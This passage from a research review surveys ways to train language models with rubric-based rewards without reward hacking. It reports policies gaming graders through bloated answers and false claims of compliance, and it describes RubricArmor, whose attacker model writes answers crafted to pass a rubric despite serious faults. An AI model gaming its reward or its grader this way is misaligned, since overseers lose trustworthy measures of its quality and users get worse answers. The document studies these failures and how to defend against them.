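In the usual weighted sum of rubric criteria, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as the right decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to write. After training on such a reward, the 4B medical policy wrote four times as much as the untrained model. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

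Judges from two model families then compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
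| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training clearly helped in writing and hurt in medicine, but the judges disagreed completely about science. The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge's preference changed with the order of the answers. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no stable preference in 93 of 300 comparisons.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical consultation these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. If the criteria in a group are independent, and the policy meets them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

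expected credit = group weight × p₁ × p₂ × …

If the policy makes the right decision about emergency care in 20% of its answers, a reminder about fluids in the same group can help it earn credit only in those answers. A weighted sum would give credit for the reminder in every answer that includes it.

The researchers scored the 4B medical policy on coverage, using HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and on appropriateness, using broader physician-written criteria that they kept out of training. Results for trained policies are averages over three runs.

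| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to what their rubrics left out. In these runs, grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way a reward combines its criteria also matters.

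In medicine, a single overall score worked as well as ProRubric. The benefit there seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and strict all-or-nothing groups may be unnecessary. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

None of the rewards brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the reward. Answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. When the two judges compared these two models without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric-trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one.

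A stronger model groups the requirements once, before training. The method may work less well with a weak grader, because each verdict covers several requirements, and giving full credit for partly met requirements was the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Sometimes a rubric simply lacks the criterion that would catch a bad answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that asks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training begins:

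1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that should pass every criterion, and states what is wrong with it.
2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

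The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The main test used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

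A repaired rubric could also make up for a weaker grader. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, GPT-4o-mini reached 71.5% with repaired rubrics, matching the stronger GLM-5.1 with unrepaired ones. The two were also level on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. Repair probably helps because the repaired criteria state the facts a grader needs. But it added less than one point for GPT-4o-mini on a set of tricky chat requests.

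The researchers then trained three Qwen policies on 2,000 user requests with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. Repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. GPT-4.1, which judged these results, is from the same family as the training grader, so the two may share some biases. The experiment also didn't compare training reward with reference reward over time, so it is only indirect evidence against reward hacking.

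Repair takes many model calls per rubric, but each rubric is repaired only once. In the main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played every role except the grader's, including attacker and quality judge. If that model is wrong about something, the attacker may not test for the error and the quality judge may not recognise it, so it can go uncorrected.

### Replacing the grader with a teacher

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the grader from training. The method relies on models satisfying a rubric much better when they can see it. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, earned 33% of the points on medical prompts without the rubric and 78% with it.

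A frozen copy of the starting policy acts as the teacher. The policy sees only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher sees the prompt, the rubric and the answer so far, and at each token it gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

loss = (1/T) × Σ D(policy's probabilities at token t, teacher's probabilities at token t)

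The sum runs over the T tokens of the answer, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Unlike GRPO, this method gives the policy separate guidance at every token.

Rezaei and colleagues compared the teacher method with GRPO on four Qwen models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's grader and GPT-5.4 as the reference judge. The average gains were about equal. On medical prompts, the teacher method gained 6.1 points and GRPO gained 5.9. On science prompts, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. GRPO needed about 1.0 million grading calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science, while the teacher method needed none.

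This method produces no verdicts, so the policy has no false positives to exploit. But the teacher is the same model as the original policy, so it makes the same factual errors and can pass on a correction only if the rubric contains it.

A one-sided rubric can also mislead a teacher. A language model that audited Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers labeled 30.5% of the claims false before training, 35.1% after training with the teacher, and 45.1% after GRPO.

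The policy is also unlikely to become much better than its teacher. In medicine, it gained only about 20% of the improvement that came from seeing the rubrics, and in science only 11%. GRPO with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, brought Qwen2.5-7B to 39.2 on science prompts, compared with 35.9 for the teacher method, though the two methods were level in medicine. The teacher method also makes the self-internalization gap less useful as a warning sign, because training directly reduces almost the same quantity.

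Other tests gave mixed results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a similar method, and the average over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6 for the 4B policy and from 44.0 to 37.6 for the 8B one. The method was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because its answers during training were limited to a quarter of the length allowed for the other methods.

Wang and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher and showed it the rubric. When Qwen3-32B, which was also the grader during reinforcement learning, scored the results, policies trained with the teacher alone did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge and had to quote evidence, the order reversed on one benchmark, a set of science questions, where the 7B policy scored 0.705 with the teacher and 0.651 with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B had apparently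 given too high a score to the policy trained on its own grades.

The best results came from using the teacher first and then reinforcement learning, which relies on the grader again. Suspicious claims of compliance appeared in 1.7% of the resulting science answers, compared with 75.2% when the policy had started by imitating complete answers. Regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Wang and colleagues regraded only the flagged answers, which limited the possible drop to 0.017.

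### What to measure during a run

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so a developer has to check whether a remedy is working in a particular run. The survey ends with a list of what studies should report, much of which applies to rubric grading.

Developers should measure the grader's error rates on the policy's own answers, at both the start and the end of training. They can have a reference judge mark a sample of these answers, then count the grader's false positives and false negatives separately. A higher false-positive rate at the end suggests that the policy has moved towards answers the grader misjudges. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the uncertainty of these rates and testing the grader with deliberately deceptive answers.

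Checking the grader against a reference judge need not be expensive. If the judge costs 20 times as much as the grader, regrading one answer in a hundred adds about 20% to the cost of grading. The same sample can provide a reference reward to plot beside the training reward. When the two diverge, an auditing agent or a person can read the answers to find out what changed.

Some researchers also use the grader's measured error rates to correct the training update. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to a few points when the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, so it is a poor remedy for errors the grader shares with the model.

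The reference judge should come from a different family than the grader, and preferably from a different family than the policy too. In the experiments with ProRubric, appropriateness also fell when scored by a judge from the training grader's family, but by less. The experiments with panels showed that judges from different families are not necessarily independent, so it helps to compare the reference judge with people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians on HealthBench's broader criteria, close to the average physician's 0.65.

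Gupta and Joshi ask for results from the best and final checkpoints, and from repeated runs. Rubric Dropout shows why both requests matter, since its benefit appeared mostly at the end of training and two runs with identical settings differed by 3 points.

Part of the evaluation should leave out the rubric, because a score based on the rubric can't show what the rubric omits or rewards too much. Judges can compare answers from the trained and untrained policies without knowing which is which, and should see each pair in both orders. The evaluation needs more than one judge, because judges reached opposite verdicts on the science policies. When judges disagree that much, the developer needs people who know the subject to read the answers.
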